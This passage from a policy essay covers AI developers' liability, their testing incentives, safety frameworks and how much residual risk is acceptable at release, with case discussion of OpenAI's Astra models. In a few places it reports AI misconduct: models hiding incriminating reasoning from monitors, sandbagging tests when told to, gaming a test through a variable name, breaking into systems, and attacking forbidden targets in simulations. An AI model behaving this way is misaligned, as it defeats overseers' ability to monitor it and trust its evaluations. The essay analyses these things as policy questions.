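Other researchers disputed what such experiments prove. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the result should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticised a related study that had used mock jurors to argue that juries manage risk badly. In a later finding unfavourable to companies, Viscusi (2002) reported in *Punitive Damages* that mock jurors could not or would not follow instructions designed to produce economically sensible awards. Judges may handle risk better, which matters because they can reduce awards. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors about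 risk than the jurors.

The last ten failures in the earlier example are the awkward case for an AI developer. The developer would argue that another safeguard would cost $8 million and prevent only $3 million of harm. That is a good defence under negligence law, but the same kind of calculation angered the mock jurors. As Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in a case about an escalator injury, the victim appears "as a person, not a probability". The users whose harmless requests a stricter filter would have blocked are not in the courtroom.

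These experiments were about cars, and jurors may react differently to AI. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, the jury consultant Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. If so, a developer without test records would have trouble persuading them otherwise.

### Does liability discourage testing?

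Ramakrishnan argues that measuring a failure rate can both help and hurt a developer in court. A company can cite its testing as proof of care, but plaintiffs can use the same record as evidence of causation and of what the company knew. This can tempt developers not to test. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test or report. AI developers face much less of that pressure, and society depends on them to discover risks that few outsiders can study.

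General Motors may show where this leads. After faulty ignition switches caused at least 13 deaths, a 315-page investigation report in 2014 mentioned no safety studies of the switch. The company had also told staff to avoid words such as "defect". Viscusi thinks GM had probably learned from its lawsuits not to put safety concerns in writing. This is plausible, but he infers it from the sequence of events. Avoiding the subject didn't protect GM from a huge recall.

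Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. The company told organisations about break-ins they had not noticed, which gave possible plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise have lacked. However, tort law may not cover losses from the break-ins, in which case disclosure was less risky for Anthropic. Ramakrishnan accepts that AI companies do not act only out of self-interest, but he sees no reason to assume that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

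Under strict liability, a developer would no longer gain by claiming ignorance, because the court would not ask whether the developer had been careful. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injuries, and evidence of recklessness could still lead to punitive damages.

The monitor from the earlier example shows how much depends on whether victims can prove causation. It costs $5 million a year and cuts failures from 40 to 10, and each failure costs $400,000. Suppose the developer can learn only by testing that it needs the monitor, and that victims can prove the model's role in a quarter of cases without the test results and in three quarters with them. The table compares this with a system whose activity logs let every victim prove causation. It leaves out the cost of the tests and assumes that a court would always recognise a failure to test as careless.

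| Rule and source of proof | Yearly cost if the developer never tests | Yearly cost if it tests and installs the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, proof depends on test results | $4 million | $8 million |
| Negligence, proof depends on test results | $4 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability, logs prove every case | $16 million | $9 million |
| Negligence, logs prove every case | $16 million | $5 million |

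When proof depends on the tests, a developer saves money by not testing under both negligence and strict liability. The saving is larger under strict liability because the developer still pays for failures after installing the monitor. With good logs, the developer saves money by testing under both rules. Strict liability has an advantage if courts often miss a failure to test. Even with logs, a developer under negligence would save money by not testing if courts caught the omission less than about 31% of the time, whereas a strictly liable developer would still save $7 million by testing.

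Developers can also choose how much evidence exists. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a criminal uses a model in a cyberattack. Victims can trace the attack more easily if the model runs on the developer's servers, which keep logs, than if the developer has published the model's weights. Publishing may therefore reduce the developer's exposure to liability while increasing the danger. Negligence law gives developers a reason not to publish, because a court could find that doing so was careless. Strict liability removes that reason because it doesn't depend on whether the developer was careless.

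*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues more optimistically that thorough safety documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure. It cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records helped nuclear operators. Regulators already require those operators to investigate many risks, so the comparison is less informative about companies that can choose not to investigate. The two views are compatible, because records help a developer that acts on them and are most dangerous to one that finds a serious problem and does nothing.

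### Requiring tests and reports

A developer with a duty to test cannot choose to stay ignorant of its failure rate. Arnold proposed such duties to US senators in 2023, along with duties to monitor, report and respond to harm after release. A duty only to report is weaker and can discourage a company from looking for failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law's definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the false police tip would not have qualified. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York now also require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols.

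Penalties have to be large enough to deter companies. GM's fine for failing to report its ignition defect was $35 million, the legal maximum. Viscusi calculates that it should have been $118 million, based on $9.1 million for each of 13 deaths. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

Independent testers make it harder for a company to avoid bad news, but only if the company hires them. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that wrongfully injures someone after failing to use competent outside evaluators, or after failing to discover and disclose the harm. In the table's first row, doubling the $4 million in damages would only make not testing as expensive as testing, while tripling it would make testing cheaper. But a developer would pay the extra damages only if a victim won a case.

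### Protecting repairs and findings

A developer might hesitate to fix a fault if the fix could be used against it in court. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 therefore bars plaintiffs from citing a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence or a defect, although they can cite it for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. California has a similar rule, but its courts do not apply it to strict product liability claims. The parents in *Raine*, who are suing in a California court, might therefore be able to cite safeguards that OpenAI added after their son's death.

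Rules of this kind protect the repair but generally not the tests that revealed the problem. A 2005 federal law gives medicine broader protection. Hospitals can send analyses of their errors to approved safety organisations, and plaintiffs usually cannot obtain those analyses, though patients can still get their medical records. A similar law for AI could reduce the legal risk of investigating an incident by protecting the developer's analysis, while still letting victims see the logs.

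Viscusi would protect the cost comparison itself. If a company followed the government's methods and found that a safety measure was not worth its cost, it could show the jury the analysis, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. If the analysis favoured the measure and the company still left it out, the company would get no protection. In the AI example, this would protect the decision to omit the $8 million layer but not a decision to omit the monitor. Someone would have to check the numbers, because a developer could make almost any safeguard look wasteful by underestimating how many failures it prevents.

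### Shields for meeting a standard

The most generous protection is a shield, which reduces or removes liability for a company that meets a safety standard. Several versions exist or have been proposed:

- **Texas:** Its AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attacks on its system. This directly rewards looking, but it applies to enforcement of that law by the state, not to lawsuits by injured people.
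- **Ohio:** Since 2018, companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework have had a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches.
- **California:** SB 813 would have given developers a defence in injury cases if a state-approved private body had certified them. It stalled in committee in 2025.
- **Congress:** The RISE Act, a Senate bill introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, if they published technical documentation and disclosed known failures. It has not become law.

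The RISE Act's condition has an obvious gap, because a developer that tests less has fewer known failures to disclose. A liability shield can also reward a developer for paperwork alone. Suppose the certificate that grants the shield requires a written safety plan but sets no limit on failures. A developer without the monitor could owe $16 million a year in ordinary negligence damages. With the certificate, it would owe nothing and would also save the monitor's $5 million cost.

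Kierans and colleagues favour certification linked to caps on liability, but they warn against superficial compliance. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, when companies followed formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts. A milder approach would let courts weigh good safeguards without granting developers immunity. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose treating an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it met the standard of care.

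A legislature could instead tie the shield to a measured failure rate, but a developer that ran its own tests could qualify by choosing easy ones. An independent body would have to choose the tests, run them on the complete system and repeat them after major updates. The shield would also need to lapse if the developer concealed a failure, so that finding and reporting one was always the cheaper choice.

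## How much residual risk is acceptable before release?

Long before anyone is hurt or sues, a developer has to decide whether to release a model that it knows will sometimes fail. If it waited for a failure rate of zero, it would never release anything, so it accepts some residual risk with every release, whether or not it says how much.

Until recently, the leading developers could mostly avoid deciding how much residual risk was acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company's models had so far been limited enough to deploy safely in the areas it tracked, even without safeguards. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, a failed filter does no harm of that kind. OpenAI no longer considers its best models that limited in cybersecurity, so the case for releasing them depends on how well the safeguards work.

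### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. Under each framework, the company names dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, and commits to safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

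| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ability triggers safeguards? (biology example) | Meaningful help for a novice creating a known threat | Significant help for someone with basic technical training making a weapon | Help for attackers with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| What standard must the company meet? | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A risk report sets out the overall risk; the strictest standards are recommendations for the whole industry | A safety case shows that the risk is acceptable |
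| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| How likely may a disaster be? | No number | No number | No number |

OpenAI's 2025 framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore meet only the second threshold. Neither document gives a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an accident each year or only one in a million.

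*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". That is a fair objection to the wording, but the governance framework is somewhat more specific about procedure. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion.

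Competition also affects these standards. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3 drops the unconditional pledge, partly on the reasoning that if a careful company stops alone, it may leave development to careless ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. The argument is sound for a single company, since an attacker refused by one model can use another. But if every company judges the risk it adds against what its rivals have already released, all of them can relax their standards in turn.

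### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

The developer of the office agent that reorders supplies might claim that the agent will not cost a business more than $2,000 in any month. The developer could support this by claiming that the payment system rejects suppliers not on an approved list and caps total spending at $2,000 a month, and that the agent cannot open other accounts or send files. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a test of the cap or a record of the agent's permissions. A critic can then challenge a specific claim, perhaps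 by showing that the agent can read an employee's saved password and use her account, which has no cap. The argument covers only this use, so giving the agent access to payroll would require a new one.

Safety cases for AI mostly use three kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that outside controls would contain the model even if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. The first is the easiest to rely on because it holds even if every safeguard fails. Once a model can cause the harm, the developer has to rely on the other two, which depend on filters, monitors and training whose failures are hard to measure.

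A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date may be tempted to assume that its system is safe too.

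### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's recent releases show how one company makes this decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI itself would set the standard for resuming development.

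OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back some larger training runs for future versions until late August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the new controls added 20% to computing during development.

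OpenAI tested Astra by giving it a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised but could not contribute ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

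The safeguards had to protect against criminals using the model and against the model attacking something on its own. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of difficult cyber jailbreaks without help from the filters, up from 59% for Sol. In simulated hacking exercises with a tempting but forbidden target, Sol tried to attack the target in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also used an estimated 200,000 graphics-processor hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, not counting the computing used by the attacking models.

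A good deal of risk remained, and OpenAI described much of it. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could underperform on tests without being detected when told to. This weakens the argument that outside controls keep the model safe, at a time when OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is incapable of serious harm.

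OpenAI released Astra because its leadership judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The company also restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities at first, and it wanted defenders to be able to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. Most of the published evidence, however, shows that Astra is safer than Sol in particular tests, not that its remaining risk is acceptable. On the jailbreak test, the share of requests that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If a successful jailbreak of Astra, the more capable model, does more than five times as much harm as one of Sol, the residual risk from such attacks has gone up.

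GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High for AI self-improvement, meaning it could substantially speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, that OpenAI found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted what they refuse. Mowshowitz argues that scores similar to the previous model's amount to a decline, because a more capable model presents a greater challenge and is more likely to recognise a test.

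Outside testing also changed the model before launch. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model with different layers switched off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that, without the filters, an early version rarely refused requests for help getting around DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one.

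The model had refused throughout when all the production safeguards were on, so a test of the complete system would have missed that one layer was doing almost nothing. SecureBio had access for 22 days before release and delivered its final report with four days left. That was long enough to catch this fault, but it left little time to fix a problem that required retraining.

### What the law requires

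Several laws now deal with risk that remains at release, but none gives a number for how much is acceptable.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or medical devices | The remaining risk from each hazard, and overall, must be acceptable | Originally from August 2026 or 2027; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest |
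| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | Set acceptance criteria, and do not proceed if the risk fails them | Published July 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers under the Act began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | January 2027 |
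| US pre-release framework | Developers that take part | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | June 2026 executive order |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating residual risk directly. A provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and then inform and train the system's users. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider usually makes that judgment itself, though authorities can later dispute it. The article covers particular high-risk uses, so it does not apply to a general chatbot merely because someone might jailbreak it.

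The Code of Practice covers the models behind such chatbots. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify a safety margin to allow for errors in their tests. They agree not to release a model whose risk is unacceptable by these criteria. Developers choose the tiers but must explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or recall a model.

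California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A developer has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it may still comply. New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

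The federal framework is formally voluntary, and the order creating it disclaims any licensing requirement, but in practice the government has influenced releases. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Because of such requests and the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market in June, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name. The government has not published a pass mark that developers could prepare to meet.

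### Why limits from other industries transfer poorly

Other dangerous industries put numbers on acceptable risk. Civil aviation sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one accident with severe core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a member of the public's annual risk of death intolerable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below about one in a million. Between those levels, a company must reduce the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

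A risk limit borrowed from one of these industries can permit many deaths when applied to a widely used AI service. If a developer allowed one fatal failure per billion messages, a service handling 2.5 billion messages a day would cause more than 900 deaths a year. A limit on each user's risk has a similar problem, because a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for each of a billion users adds up to 1,000 deaths a year.

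Britain also has a benchmark for large accidents, which better fits the catastrophes that AI laws cover. The Health and Safety Executive suggests that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be no more than one in 5,000 per year. California's AI law also sets its threshold at about 50 casualties. But a developer could not confirm such a low rate by waiting to see whether accidents occur, since the $3/n$ rule would require 15,000 years without one.

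Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty, and they deal with it by estimating how often each pump or valve fails and combining the results. This is harder for AI safeguards because attackers look for the weakest point, and newly published techniques can change how often a safeguard fails. An AI developer would have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how skilled they will be and what they will discover next year, and repeat the exercise whenever it changed the model.

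These problems make a numerical limit a poor pass-or-fail test for AI, though it could still be useful for planning. If a government set the limit at a one-in-5,000 annual chance of 50 deaths, developers would have to explain which assumptions kept their estimate below it. Critics could then dispute those assumptions, which is difficult when the standard only requires "sufficient" safeguards.

### Who should decide

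A developer that sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges the results has an obvious conflict of interest. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the frameworks also assess the wrong thing. They mainly check whether a model stays within boundaries its developer drew, which is closer to security than to safety. Under an international standard, a system is safe if it is free of intolerable risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's values. A model can therefore stay within its developer's boundaries and still be unsafe for the people around it.

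Developers reply that they do not decide alone. OpenAI consults outside specialists, gives independent testers access and has a board committee that oversees its leadership. For one biology test, it set a threshold of 30% after surveying 20 independent experts. It later retired the test, partly because some versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name that each question had only one right answer. Retiring a faulty test is sensible, but outsiders have little basis for holding a company to account when the company being tested chooses the experts, sets the threshold and decides when to replace the test.

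Companies also know their models better than anyone else does, and they say they would accept common rules. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Developers' knowledge is a good reason to let them measure the risk, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much of it other people should bear.

In September 2026 US senators discussed a way to separate the two tasks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators call this a duty of care, a term also used in negligence law. In a negligence case the victim has to prove carelessness after an injury, but under the proposal the developer would have to prove its care to an official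 beforehand. Someone would still have to decide what is reasonable, and the proposal's effect would depend on whether the secretary could block a release when the proof fell short.

A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, recommended that Congress also require evaluations during development and internal use. The incidents of 2026 support his recommendation, since testing only at release would have come too late for most of them.

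Some plaintiffs want a court to decide how much risk is acceptable. On November 12, 2026, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order barring them from further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand.

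Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. These admissions make it hard for the companies to call the danger fanciful. But Amodei's figure is about the future of AI as a whole, so a judge could not use it to work out the risk of developing or releasing a particular model.

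Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to the practice, which may help the nonprofits. Even if the plaintiffs won, an order would bind only these five companies, so some of the risk might move to developers elsewhere.

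Florida made a narrower request in September, which a court might find easier to grant. It asked for an order stopping OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, and that standards should apply to the whole industry. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No existing test could show that OpenAI had met that condition.

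### Options between release and refusal

A developer has options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. Residual risk depends on how often people use a system, how often it fails and how much harm each failure does, and a developer can reduce any of these. The table gives an invented example for an agent that handles payments.

| Release | Tasks a month | Serious failure rate | Average harm | Expected harm a month |
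|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Smaller scale | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Fewer permissions: the agent prepares payments but a person sends them | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Vetted users only | 2 million | 1 in 500,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

A smaller release also provides limited evidence about how safe the next one will be. After a million tasks without a serious failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance that the next million will also pass without one, but only about a 9% chance for the next ten million. This favours expanding in modest steps and pausing between them to look for failures.

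OpenAI released Astra's cyber capabilities in stages, first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that required writing a sample attack to prove a flaw was real, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Even approved users got full help with only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests. Staged access gives defenders most of what they need while withholding the same help from the public. It also makes defenders' accounts valuable to thieves, so OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security.

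Limited permissions still work after clever wording has fooled the agent, but they make it less useful. In the table's example, a person has to send every payment and may stop checking them after thousands have been correct.

Finally, a developer can prepare to withdraw a model quickly. Suppose an update makes the agent in the table fail ten times as often. The failures would cost $50 million over a month, but only about $5 million if the developer noticed and restored the old version within three days. Doing so requires live monitoring, a tested older version, and someone with the authority to act at night or over a weekend. The developer must also keep control of the model, which it loses by publishing the weights. Quick withdrawal works well against failures that accumulate but does little about a single catastrophic one, such as the release of a pathogen, so a developer needs much stronger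 evidence of safety before releasing a model that could contribute to a catastrophe.
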